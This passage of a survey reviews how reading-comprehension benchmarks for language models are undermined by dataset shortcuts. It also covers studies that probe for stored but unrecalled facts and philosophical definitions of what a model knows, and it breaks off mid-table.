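These systems all used older designs than BERT, which raised scores on many tests after it came out in late 2018. One of these tests was the argument reasoning comprehension task, in which a system is given a reason and a claim and must choose which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. For example, if the reason is "The bridge is a hundred years old" and the claim is "The council should close the bridge", the correct warrant could be "Bridges that old are unsafe" and the wrong one "Bridges that old are still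 safe".

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) concluded that a system could not solve its test by looking at words and phrases alone. A simple language model did no better than guessing on it.

BERT scored 77% on a test of argument comprehension, three points below the average for people without training. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) concluded that statistical cues in the dataset accounted for the entire result, and that a range of other models used them too. When they built a new version of the test to counter the cues, every model's score fell to chance level.

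The original designers may have come close to the same discovery. In each item, the wrong warrant supports the opposite claim. If bridges that old are still safe, for example, the council should leave the bridge open. Reversing the claim therefore makes the wrong warrant the right one. When the designers added these mirrored items to the training data, their neural models did no better than guessing. Every warrant in the mirrored data is right once and wrong once, so its words alone can't predict the answer.

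The most complete drop in this literature, all the way to chance, comes from a two-option test of arguments that has no passage to search. The distractor experiment on SQuAD is a better guide to how much of a reading score might depend on cues. In that experiment, the systems kept more than half of their points when tested with a single random distractor.

### Corrupted training and test data

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT for reading comprehension on each of five span-extraction datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions, which uses questions from Google's search logs. They then damaged the data in several ways.

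Sen and Saffari first replaced correct answers in the training data with random strings from the same passage. With 90% of the answers wrong, the SQuAD model still reached an F1 of 32.1 on answerable questions, compared with 78.5 after normal training. They found this suspicious and inferred that some test questions must be trivial. But the model may instead have learned from the remaining 10%, because a dataset of SQuAD's size still contains thousands of correct answers, which follow a consistent pattern, while the random ones follow none. However, TriviaQA has almost as many training questions and its model dropped to zero, so the datasets differ in how much correct data a model needs to learn from them.

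Next, they shuffled the sentences in each test passage. The SQuAD score fell only from 75.6 to 70.5. This shows that most SQuAD questions don't depend on sentence order, but it isn't good evidence of cheating. If one sentence contains the answer, a person could find it in a shuffled passage too.

Finally, they shortened or removed the questions. With no question, the SQuAD model scored 49.5, about the same as it would have earned by declining every time, because about half of the SQuAD questions they tested it on were unanswerable. The result on Natural Questions is clearer. The F1 was 73.5 with full questions and 50.3 with only the first word. A program with no training in question answering, which returned the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and so on, scored 35.9.

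Sen and Saffari tested every model on all five datasets and found that more models answered a question correctly when it shared more words with its passage. When an unanswerable question shared many words with the passage, fewer models correctly declined to answer. Word matching therefore helped models on datasets they had never trained on. The argument from success on many tests depends on different tests having mostly unrelated cues, but several of these tests share word overlap as a cue.

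### Why training favours shortcuts

A system learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on the training items. This process rewards correct answers regardless of how the system reaches them. If a simple rule such as "find the only date" answers most items correctly, learning it removes most of the errors, and the few that remain do little to move the weights toward a more sophisticated method.

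Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, tested this explanation by controlling how many training items had a shortcut. They took SQuAD items and made two versions of each, one with a shortcut and one without. In one example, the passage without a shortcut says that Forbes rated Beyoncé "the most powerful female musician" and then mentions another singer, Lisa. The question asks who "was named the most influential music girl", a paraphrase made by translating the original question into German, then Chinese, then back into English. A system needs to recognise the paraphrase to choose between the two names. The shortcut version omits the sentence about Lisa, so Beyoncé is the only possible answer to a "who" question.

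As the share of shortcut questions in BiDAF's training data rose from zero to 90%, its F1 on the challenging versions of the questions fell from 69% to 55%. BERT scored higher overall but showed the same decline, as did both models on a second dataset built around word matching.

So even BiDAF could learn to handle paraphrases when the training data required it. Lai and colleagues also found that models learned shortcut questions earlier in training than challenging ones, and they argue that this early success hinders models from learning harder skills. The items are artificial, and inspection showed that six of 36 answerable challenging questions did not need the paraphrase. But because the two versions match so closely, a difference in topic or style is unlikely to explain the drop.

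### Competency problems

By 2021, researchers had catalogued many cues without agreeing on what made a correlation illegitimate. Matt Gardner, who had earlier defended question answering as a format, proposed a strict answer with a new group of colleagues. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the label. For a task with two labels, y, and features xᵢ such as the presence of a word, the condition is:

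p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every i

They call a task that meets the condition a competency problem. In their example, the word "amazing" in a film review usually signals that the review is positive, and a commercial classifier would do well to use it. But a competent speaker knows that "amazing" can be sarcastic or follow a "not", and works out the meaning from how the words combine. A test that a system can pass by spotting "amazing" can't show whether the system can work out meaning in this way.

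To explain how real datasets come to violate the condition, they model a biased writer. The writer thinks of items at random from a balanced pool. If an item combines a certain word with label B, the writer rejects it with probability r and thinks of another. Out of every 200 items with the word, 100 have label A and all of them survive, while 100(1 − r) of those with label B survive. The share with label A is then:

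100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is 1/(2 − r), which is 50% when r = 0, 67% when r = 0.5 and 91% when r = 0.9. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that people write this way, only that the result resembles what writers' biases produce. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't help, because the share doesn't depend on the number of items. Adding more writers helps if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if they all read the same worked example in the instructions.

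The model leads to a test for artifacts. Let n be the number of times a word occurs, p̂ the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ the share expected without bias:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Suppose a word occurs in 400 NLI hypotheses, and 60% of those hypotheses are labeled "contradiction". With three labels, p₀ is one third. The denominator is √(0.222 / 400), or about 0.0236, and z is 0.267 / 0.0236, or about 11.3. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI, so they set a demanding threshold to avoid flagging words by chance. Their settings require a z of about 5, which this word easily exceeds.

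A high z is strong evidence that a skew exists, but the skew may be small. A word that occurs 40,000 times and has the label "contradiction" in only 36% of cases also gets a z of about 11.3, though a system would gain very little by relying on it. Many of the words the test flagged in SNLI are like this. The two with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to".

Gardner and colleagues tested whether models pick up even these slight skews. They gave trained NLI models only a single word as input, and compared 50 high-z words with 50 low-z words for each label. On SNLI, high-z words raised the model's probability for the associated label more than low-z words did, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a far smaller dataset, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. They caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural, and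 a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

They also applied the test to the questions in BoolQ, a true reading-comprehension benchmark, and found that many words leaned towards the answer "yes". Some of that could be because about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes" and they measured the words against an even split.

### Are all these correlations spurious?

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, disputes the claim that all correlations between words and labels have the same status. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. In the review "The pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. A system that relies on "pizza"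 will therefore fail when the reviewers change, while relying on "amazing" is much safer.

He makes the point precise with a toy grammar that generates reviews of pizza and sushi. A parameter α controls how strongly the food correlates with the sentiment, and the share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive, although changing the food in a sentence never changes its sentiment. The z-test would correctly flag the word "pizza".

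But the test can also miss a word that matters. If half of all reviews contain a negation such as "wasn't", and negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, then neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment by itself. Adding or removing either word can still reverse the sentiment. Any departure from this balance gives at least one of the words some predictive value, even if no one is biased. Real language has many more words and constructions than this example, so Eisenstein expects almost no real dataset to satisfy the competency condition. He concludes that researchers need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are harmful.

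*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) takes a similar view. It separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label partly depends on, such as a negation, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Eisenstein mainly asks which cues will cause a system to fail in a new setting. Gardner and colleagues ask what a score can prove about understanding, so they consider even a reliable cue a problem if it lets a system ignore the rest of the sentence. The link between "when" and a date in SQuAD will hold in almost any text, so Eisenstein would have little reason to remove it. But that link still makes a correct answer to the Sony question poor evidence of comprehension.

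### What partial-input baselines can establish

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, cite SQuAD's good result in Kaushik and Lipton's study as an example of a conclusion that a partial-input baseline can't support. A low score means that the model found no usable pattern in the part of the input it received, but the dataset may still contain a trivial pattern that requires both parts.

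Two altered versions of SNLI show that a dataset can contain cues that a partial-input baseline misses. The first includes three copies of each item, one with each label, and replaces the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model gets the same sentence with three different labels and can do no better than chance, while a model with the full item can take the answer from the premise. A premise-only baseline would expose this cue, so the second version hides the label in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. For example, A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. Neither code word reveals the label alone, but a model with both can answer every item without understanding the text.

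They then looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI. A BERT-based model scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the items that had seemed hard. In one such item, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". A camera doesn't contradict crying, but captions in the training data that end in "camera" tend to describe smiling children, and workers had contradicted them by writing that a child was crying.

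Word overlap on SQuAD is a cue that a system can detect only if it has both the question and the passage. Question-only and passage-only baselines therefore miss it. SQuAD passes both baseline checks, but Jia and Liang's distractors, which exploit word overlap, sharply lowered systems' scores on it.

According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), a hypothesis-only score shows that the dataset contains predictive information, but a separate experiment is needed to tell whether a model given the whole item uses that information. A successful baseline does not prove that full models rely on it, because a model that reads the premise carefully would still get the easy items right.

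*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes the usual ways to test whether a model relies on a cue. Researchers can test it on new items in which the cue points to the wrong answer, or on items from writers whose habits were not in its training data. A more exact method is to move the cue in a single item while keeping everything relevant to the answer the same. If the model's answer changes to match the cue, the cue caused the change.

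## The case that scores understate what models know

Suppose someone asks a model which volcano's eruption led to the loss of corn in New England in 1816, and it answers "Krakatoa" instead of "Tambora". The model may have stored nothing about Tambora's role, or it may have stored the fact and failed to produce it. The answer scores zero in both cases. Researchers who think the second case is common argue that scores understate what models know.

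This evidence comes from closed-book questions, so it bears on stored facts and only indirectly on how well a model reads a passage. It is relevant to reading benchmarks because researchers often take a low score without the passage as a sign that a model didn't already have the answers. That inference is safe for yesterday's news, but riskier for Wikipedia articles if models often fail to produce facts they have stored.

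### Ranking answers instead of grading one

A single answer is a crude measure of what a model has stored, because a different wording or a second try can produce another answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, rank answers instead. They collect many plausible answers to a question and use information from the model to give each one a score, S. Then they compare every correct answer with every wrong one:

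K = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher S) / (all pairs)

K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. The full definition averages K over rewordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording of each question.

K depends on how S is computed. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which also determine what it writes. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model labels the answer correct when asked to judge it. An internal score can also use the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing output. They define a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than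 every external score, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are some of the scores from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Internal score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
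| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, and the correct answer has the higher internal score in all eight, even though the model would usually write "BMW". But K depends only on the order of the scores. No internal score in the table reaches 0.5, so anyone who used it to accept or reject answers one at a time would probably have rejected the correct answer "Volvo Buses" too.

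### Reading answers out of activations

The internal score came from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read information out of a model's activations. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a question and a candidate answer, as if the model had written that answer.
2. Record the activations at one layer of the model as a list of numbers, h.
3. Multiply each number by a weight, add up the results, and convert the total into a probability that the answer is correct: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).
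4. Adjust the weights, w, and the constant, b, until p is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones in a set of labelled examples.

Gekhman and colleagues used 2,000 training questions for each model, each with one correct and one wrong answer. They trained a probe for every layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions.

They trained the probe only on questions the model had answered correctly, and sampled more answers from the same model to get wrong ones. With a random mix of questions, most correct answers would come from questions the model could answer, and most wrong ones from questions it couldn't. The probe might then learn to detect the model's uncertainty about a question, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to that question.

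The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, used another language model to mark them, and added the reference answer if it hadn't come up.

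The probe had a higher K than every external score for all three models and all four question types. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external score was always the model's own judgement of whether an answer was correct, so the models were better at checking answers than at writing them.

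On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. Yet on 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never written it. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because with 100 different wrong answers in the list, a random score would rank the reference answer first only about 1% of the time.

Some of the hidden knowledge could be used to improve accuracy. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the samples raised it to 32.0%. Most of the possible gain would therefore come from answers that the models almost never wrote.

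### Objections to probes

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so the probe may learn to do the task itself. A high K would then partly measure what the probe learned from those examples, not what the model had stored. The comparison in *Inside-Out* may have this problem, because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores were computed without any.

Gekhman and colleagues limited their probe to adding up weighted activations, so it could do little reasoning of its own. They removed any training question that appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. The probe therefore couldn't have learned the tested facts in training. Ranking answers to the same question also guards against a probe that only detects uncertainty, because such a probe would score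 those answers similarly.

These precautions are less effective against cues in the answers. Every correct training answer matched the reference form of the name exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. A probe might learn that well-formed names tend to be right, and the reference answers added to the test were well-formed too. This can't easily explain the whole result, because many of the wrong candidates must also have been well-formed names. A partial-input baseline, like those used for natural-language inference, would measure the problem by testing a probe that never saw the question. If that probe ranked the answers nearly as well, the ranking would depend little on stored facts. Training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels would also show how much it can learn without using the model's knowledge.

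The other objection is that a model may not use the information a probe finds. A probe can detect information in a model's activations even if later layers don't use it. The probe's success would then show that the information is present in the model's computation, but not that the model can use it to answer questions.

Gekhman and colleagues claim only that the models contain the information, and one successful internal score is enough to show that. They also cite earlier studies in which researchers altered a model's activations and got correct answers to questions it had previously got wrong, so at least some such information can affect the output. Those studies don't establish that the information about spouses and record labels in Gekhman and colleagues' own test can do so. Their result for the models' own judgements is more direct evidence. When the models were asked to check an answer,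 their ordinary token probabilities reflected some knowledge that their written answers hadn't shown, and no probe was involved.

### Encoding and recall without a probe

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, avoid both objections by using only models' written answers. This also lets them test commercial models, whose owners don't release activations. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

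| Tests | Task | For this fact |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Complete the source text | The start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name |
| Encoding | Answer a question after the source text | The same extract without its unfinished sentence, then a question asking for the bassist's name |
| Knowledge | Direct question, in two wordings | Who was the bassist? |
| Knowledge | Reverse question, in two wordings | Which band did Paterson form with the three others? |

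The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse ones. The encoding tasks look like reading-comprehension items with the answer removed from the passage. They recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the training data, on the assumption that a stored fact is easiest to retrieve in that context.

A model answers each question eight times, and another model marks the answers. If c of them are correct and i are incorrect, the grade is g = c / (c + i), and the model passes if g is above 0.5. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks. It counts as known only if the model passes all four closed-book questions. (Whether this deserves the name of knowledge is a philosophical matter.)

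Calderon and colleagues tested knowledge both with and without thinking, which here means intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. They left thinking out of the encoding tests, so that a model couldn't pass by working the answer out from other facts. The combinations give five profiles, shown here for four of the 13 models as percentages of facts:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
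|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts, OpenAI's GPT-5 encoded 95%, and the later GPT-5.2 encoded 92%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion weights cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models have stored nearly all of these facts and that recall is now the main obstacle.

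The facts all come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, so the percentages may not apply to more obscure material. The extract also contains about 100 words of context, which could help a model guess. The researchers used an automated filter to exclude guessable answers, but it probably missed some.

### "Any" against "all"

The scoring rules could produce a gap between encoding and knowledge by themselves, because a model needs only one success to count as having encoded a fact and four to count as knowing it. Suppose a model passes every task with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Then:

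- encoded: 1 − 0.2² = 96%
- known: 0.8⁴ = 41%

This imaginary model is equally good at every task, including recall, yet 57% of the facts (0.96 × 0.59) would look like facts it had encoded but couldn't recall.

Several of the reported results are evidence against such simple noise. If GPT-5 passed each task independently with the same probability, that probability would have to be 0.78 for it to encode 95.3% of facts, and it would then know only about 38% of them. It actually knew 62% without thinking. Its passes and failures therefore cluster, with some facts easy in every task and others hard.

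Calderon and colleagues also checked how much their results depend on chance variation in the eight answers. They repeatedly redrew the answers from those they had collected and recounted the facts that passed. For each of four tasks, 90% of the recounts fell within a range of less than one percentage point. If each fact had an independent 80% chance of passing on every recount, the range for 2,150 facts would be about 3.29 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,150), or 2.8 points. Most facts would therefore pass or fail as they did before. Encoding also stayed near saturation when they raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99.

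That leaves a kind of variation that redrawing the answers can't reveal. A particular question may suit a particular model badly and fail every time. Suppose GPT-5 always passes on 51% of the facts, and on the rest has a 69% chance of finding any given task suitable, whether the task tests encoding or knowledge:

- encoded: 0.51 + 0.49 × (1 − 0.31²) = 95.3%
- known: 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.69⁴ = 62.1%

These results almost exactly match GPT-5's, but they come from a model that gets no help from the source text. GPT-5 may not work this way, but the example shows that the two totals aren't enough to distinguish a real difficulty with recall from ordinary unevenness between questions. Comparing the pass rate on each encoding task alone with the pass rate on a single direct question could distinguish them. The five profiles combine the tasks, so they don't allow this comparison.

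The same problem affects the finding that rare facts are stored but hard to recall. For Gemini 3 Pro, the encoding rate was 99.5% for facts from the most-visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% for facts from the least-visited fifth. Among encoded facts, direct recall was 84.6% for the popular ones and 63.3% for the rare ones. The rules would produce a small gap in encoding and a large one in recall if rare facts were simply harder in every task. With pass rates of 93% for popular facts and 77% for rare ones on every task, the encoding rates would be 99.5% and 94.7%, while knowledge would be 75% and 35%.

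Comparisons that apply the same rule to direct and reverse questions are better evidence. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. The disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared in multiple-choice form, where nine of the 13 models did better on them than on direct questions. So the models could often pick out "Love and Money" as Paterson's band when they couldn't name it unaided. Multiple-choice options can contain cues, but this pattern would be hard to explain if the models lacked the facts entirely.

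### What thinking recovers

In models trained to use it, thinking recovered between 40% and 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20% of those that weren't encoded. Part of this could again be chance, since a second attempt will sometimes succeed. But GPT-5 with thinking recovered 64%, whereas a fresh attempt at the four questions in the invented example above would succeed only 23% of the time on the harder facts.

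Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps models answer correctly. Thinking might make answers more varied, so a correct one turns up more often. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, for example by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester and that new Manchester bands used to play at the Boardwalk club. Or it might help the model find the stored fact itself.

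Greater variety can't be the main reason that models trained to think improved, because their eight answers became more consistently correct. The Gemma models, which thought only because they were prompted to, became less consistent, so variety may account for their gains. It is harder to rule out that the models inferred the answers. A model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it, which would produce the same difference between encoded and other facts. Calderon and colleagues prefer the recall explanation because it is simpler, since each question needs only one fact, but they didn't directly test the two explanations against each other.

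### Supplying the first token

If a model has stored an answer and only has trouble starting it, a small hint should be enough. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) put the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion weights, on three English sets of closed-book questions. Their main results exclude one-token answers, about a tenth of the total, because the hint would reveal the whole answer.

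The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The share was between 40% and 50% in all but the three weakest models, and it didn't fall as model size increased. A random token in the same position lowered accuracy in every model. In tests on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy.

Not all of these corrections prove that the model had stored the fact, because the hint itself contains information. Someone who doesn't know where the 1900 Olympics took place may well guess Paris on hearing that the city begins with "P". Sok and colleagues therefore separated errors by whether the correct start of the answer was already among the model's likely first tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was true of 43% of errors, and there the hint only helped select among options that were already likely without it. The hint also corrected 40% of the other 57%, and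 in those cases it could have supplied information missing from the model's memory.

They tested those cases with a control that gives each question a right hint and a wrong one. It can be illustrated with the Olympics of 1900 in Paris and of 1908 in London:

1. Pair two questions that have the same type of answer, such as a place.
2. Match them so that, for a given question, the model considers the correct start and its partner's start about equally likely beforehand.
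3. Give each question its own first token and then its partner's. The 1900 question gets "P" and "L", and so does the 1908 question.
4. Compare how confidently the model continues from each start, measured by how far it concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens.

If the model has stored something about the 1900 Olympics, it should continue better from "P" than from "L". If the hint only gave it information about spelling, it should continue equally well from both, because each begins the name of a plausible city. Swapping the hints between two questions also cancels out peculiarities of the tokens, such as "Leon" nearly always being followed by "ardo", because each token is the right hint for one question and the wrong hint for the other.

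The right and wrong hints changed the answers about equally often. Llama 3.1 8B dropped its original answer on 74% of questions with the right hint and on 78% with the wrong one, so a change of answer isn't a sign of recognition. But the four models tested were more confident after the right hint than after the wrong one on 60% to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%.

That result is stronger than it sounds, because many of these questions concern facts the models couldn't complete even with the right hint. Llama 3.1 8B answered 30.1% of them correctly when given the right hint, and 25.3% when the researchers used whichever continuation the model was more confident in. Since wrong hints almost never led to correct answers, confidence must have picked the right hint in about five out of six of the cases where that hint led to the correct answer. Some of those hints may be openings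 with only one likely ending, which the model would complete confidently after any question.

The preference could still come from partial knowledge of the fact, because the control matched answers only by seven broad types, such as person, location and date. A model that has stored only that a question concerns Brazil might continue more confidently from the start of a Portuguese name. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preference remained under finer type matching, which makes this explanation less likely for that model.

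Sok and colleagues also had the models reason through each question 16 times without a hint. Llama 3.1 8B was correct at least once for 77% of the errors that the hint had fixed, compared with 59% of all its errors. Calderon and colleagues' criterion for encoding has the model complete the source text without thinking, so Sok and colleagues are wrong to present their test as the same criterion. Their test also uses an even more lenient "any" rule, since one success in 16 attempts is enough. The comparison shows that the model could more easily reach the correct answers by other means when the hint had fixed its errors, but it doesn't show that the model had encoded those answers.

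The models could rarely use this ability on their own. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 first characters and keep the answer it scored highest, accuracy rose only about as much as with beam search, an ordinary method of comparing several possible answers. A correct answer was among the candidates for two-thirds of the questions. The model was usually more confident when continuing from the correct first character than from most of the others, but less confident than when continuing from the wrong one it had originally preferred.

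## The case that knowledge must be defined before it is tested

Llama 3.1 8B completed many answers correctly once researchers supplied the first token. Whether it already knew those answers depends on what counts as knowing, which more experiments of the same kind would not settle. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore argue that a score shows little until someone defines what it means for a model to hold the knowledge.

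### Five definitions of knowing

Much of the research on stored facts credits a model with a fact if it completes one sentence correctly, such as "The capital of Germany is ___". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model that writes "Berlin" there may write "Hamburg" when the sentence is worded differently. They looked for a better standard in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and adapted five definitions to language models.

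One definition equates knowledge with true belief. A model believes a statement, p, if it has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives. The philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who defends this definition, argues that no belief stands alone, so Fierro and colleagues require three things of the model:

1. It believes p.
2. It believes every statement that follows from p.
3. It believes nothing that implies p is false.

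The second condition covers consistency over rewordings as well as related facts, because a rewording of p follows from p. No person fully meets this condition, since it would require anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem. A predictive definition, based on J. L. Austin's work, is more realistic. It requires the model to get most of the relevant consequences of p right, and Fierro and colleagues suggest 95% as a possible threshold.

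Justified true belief requires a reason for the belief, but not full coherence. For a model, the reason could be a training document that states the fact, or a sound chain of reasoning. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a belief held for a reason can still be true by luck. Suppose a man sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, but only because there is a real sheep in the field that he can't see. Linda Zagzebski's definition of knowledge excludes this case because it requires the believer to reach the truth through intellectual virtue, which means aiming at the truth and succeeding because of that aim.

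Critics make a similar demand when they object that a system can answer the Sony question from a surface cue, by picking the only date in the passage.

The fifth definition comes from Timothy Williamson, who treats knowledge as basic and denies that it can be analysed into belief plus something else. Fierro and colleagues take this to mean that a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank". That is a loose interpretation, because knowledge could be basic without being kept in a separate store.

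They then asked Llama 3 8B about platypuses. The model's answers lead to different verdicts on whether it knows that platypuses are mammals:

| Standard | What a tester must show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The model answers "yes" when asked if platypuses are mammals | Knows |
| Coherent true belief | Its other answers agree with this one | Doesn't know: it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't |
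| Predictive | It gets most relevant consequences right | Knows: mammals mostly don't lay eggs |
| Justified true belief | It has a sound reason | Knows: it gave a correct explanation |
| Intellectual virtue | Its answer results from aiming at the truth | Not tested |
| Knowledge bank | The fact is in the bank | Knows, if the bank holds everything it states |

The negative verdict is questionable. People also say that mammals don't lay eggs, as they say that birds fly, without denying exceptions. When Fierro and colleagues asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model wrote that monotremes, the group that includes platypuses, are mammals that lay eggs. The apparent contradiction may therefore come from a loosely worded question. The verdict on justification is also uncertain, because a model can write a correct explanation that played no part in producing its original answer.

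Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Intellectual virtue was the most popular definition of knowledge among philosophers, with 62% agreeing, and it tied with justified true belief among computer scientists at 57%. Among philosophers, 49% rejected true belief as a definition, while 52% of computer scientists accepted it. Asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of computer scientists said no and 34% said yes.

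The respondents were volunteers, and only about 38 were computer scientists, so small differences mean little. The survey also left out the requirement that beliefs be coherent, which may have made true belief look less demanding than it is. Still, many respondents favoured intellectual virtue, which is a problem for testing because there is no agreed test for it.

### Tacit knowledge

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) uses a definition of knowledge that depends on how a model produces its answers. The definition comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program has explicit knowledge if it looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. It merely conforms if its answers fit the rule, whatever produces them. Tacit knowledge requires an internal structure that causes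 the answers, even if nobody can read the fact directly from that structure.

Davies set three conditions, which Budding illustrates with questions about the Eiffel Tower:

- The inputs and outputs have meanings. Sentences about the tower and the answer "Paris" clearly do.
- One internal mechanism contributes to every answer that depends on the tower's location.
- Inputs about the tower share some physical feature that engages this mechanism.

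A model could instead have memorised "Paris" separately for each wording of the question. Its answers might be the same, but an intervention could reveal the difference. Altering a shared mechanism would change every answer about the tower's location, while altering one memorised pair would change only that answer. This precisely defines the difference between a stored fact and a memorised test item, which a score can't do.

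Davies thought that neural networks failed the third condition because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. Budding argues that similar representations are enough, and that language models give similar representations to inputs with similar meanings. Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, to change its answers about particular facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The edits usually carried over to reworded prompts and left most answers about unrelated facts unchanged.

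Budding calls this evidence preliminary. When another team repeated the work, edits in other parts of the network were about as effective as edits where the fact seemed to be stored. A successful edit therefore doesn't establish where the model stored the original fact. She also leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in the ordinary sense. Her evidence concerns facts in the weights, so it doesn't show how a model uses a passage.

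### Construct validity in a reading test

Psychologists often measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality or intelligence. They call each of these a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its designers claim it does.

A reading test that contains only questions like "When did Mount Tambora erupt?" covers too little of reading comprehension, because a system can answer by finding a date in the passage. It also measures something besides reading, because a model that has stored the date doesn't need the passage. More questions of the same kind would make the score more precise without fixing either fault.

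Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, use the psychology of reading to set out what a test should cover. They distinguish three levels and illustrate them with a children's story in which a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps, wanders off and goes into a forest:

| Level | What the reader works out | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
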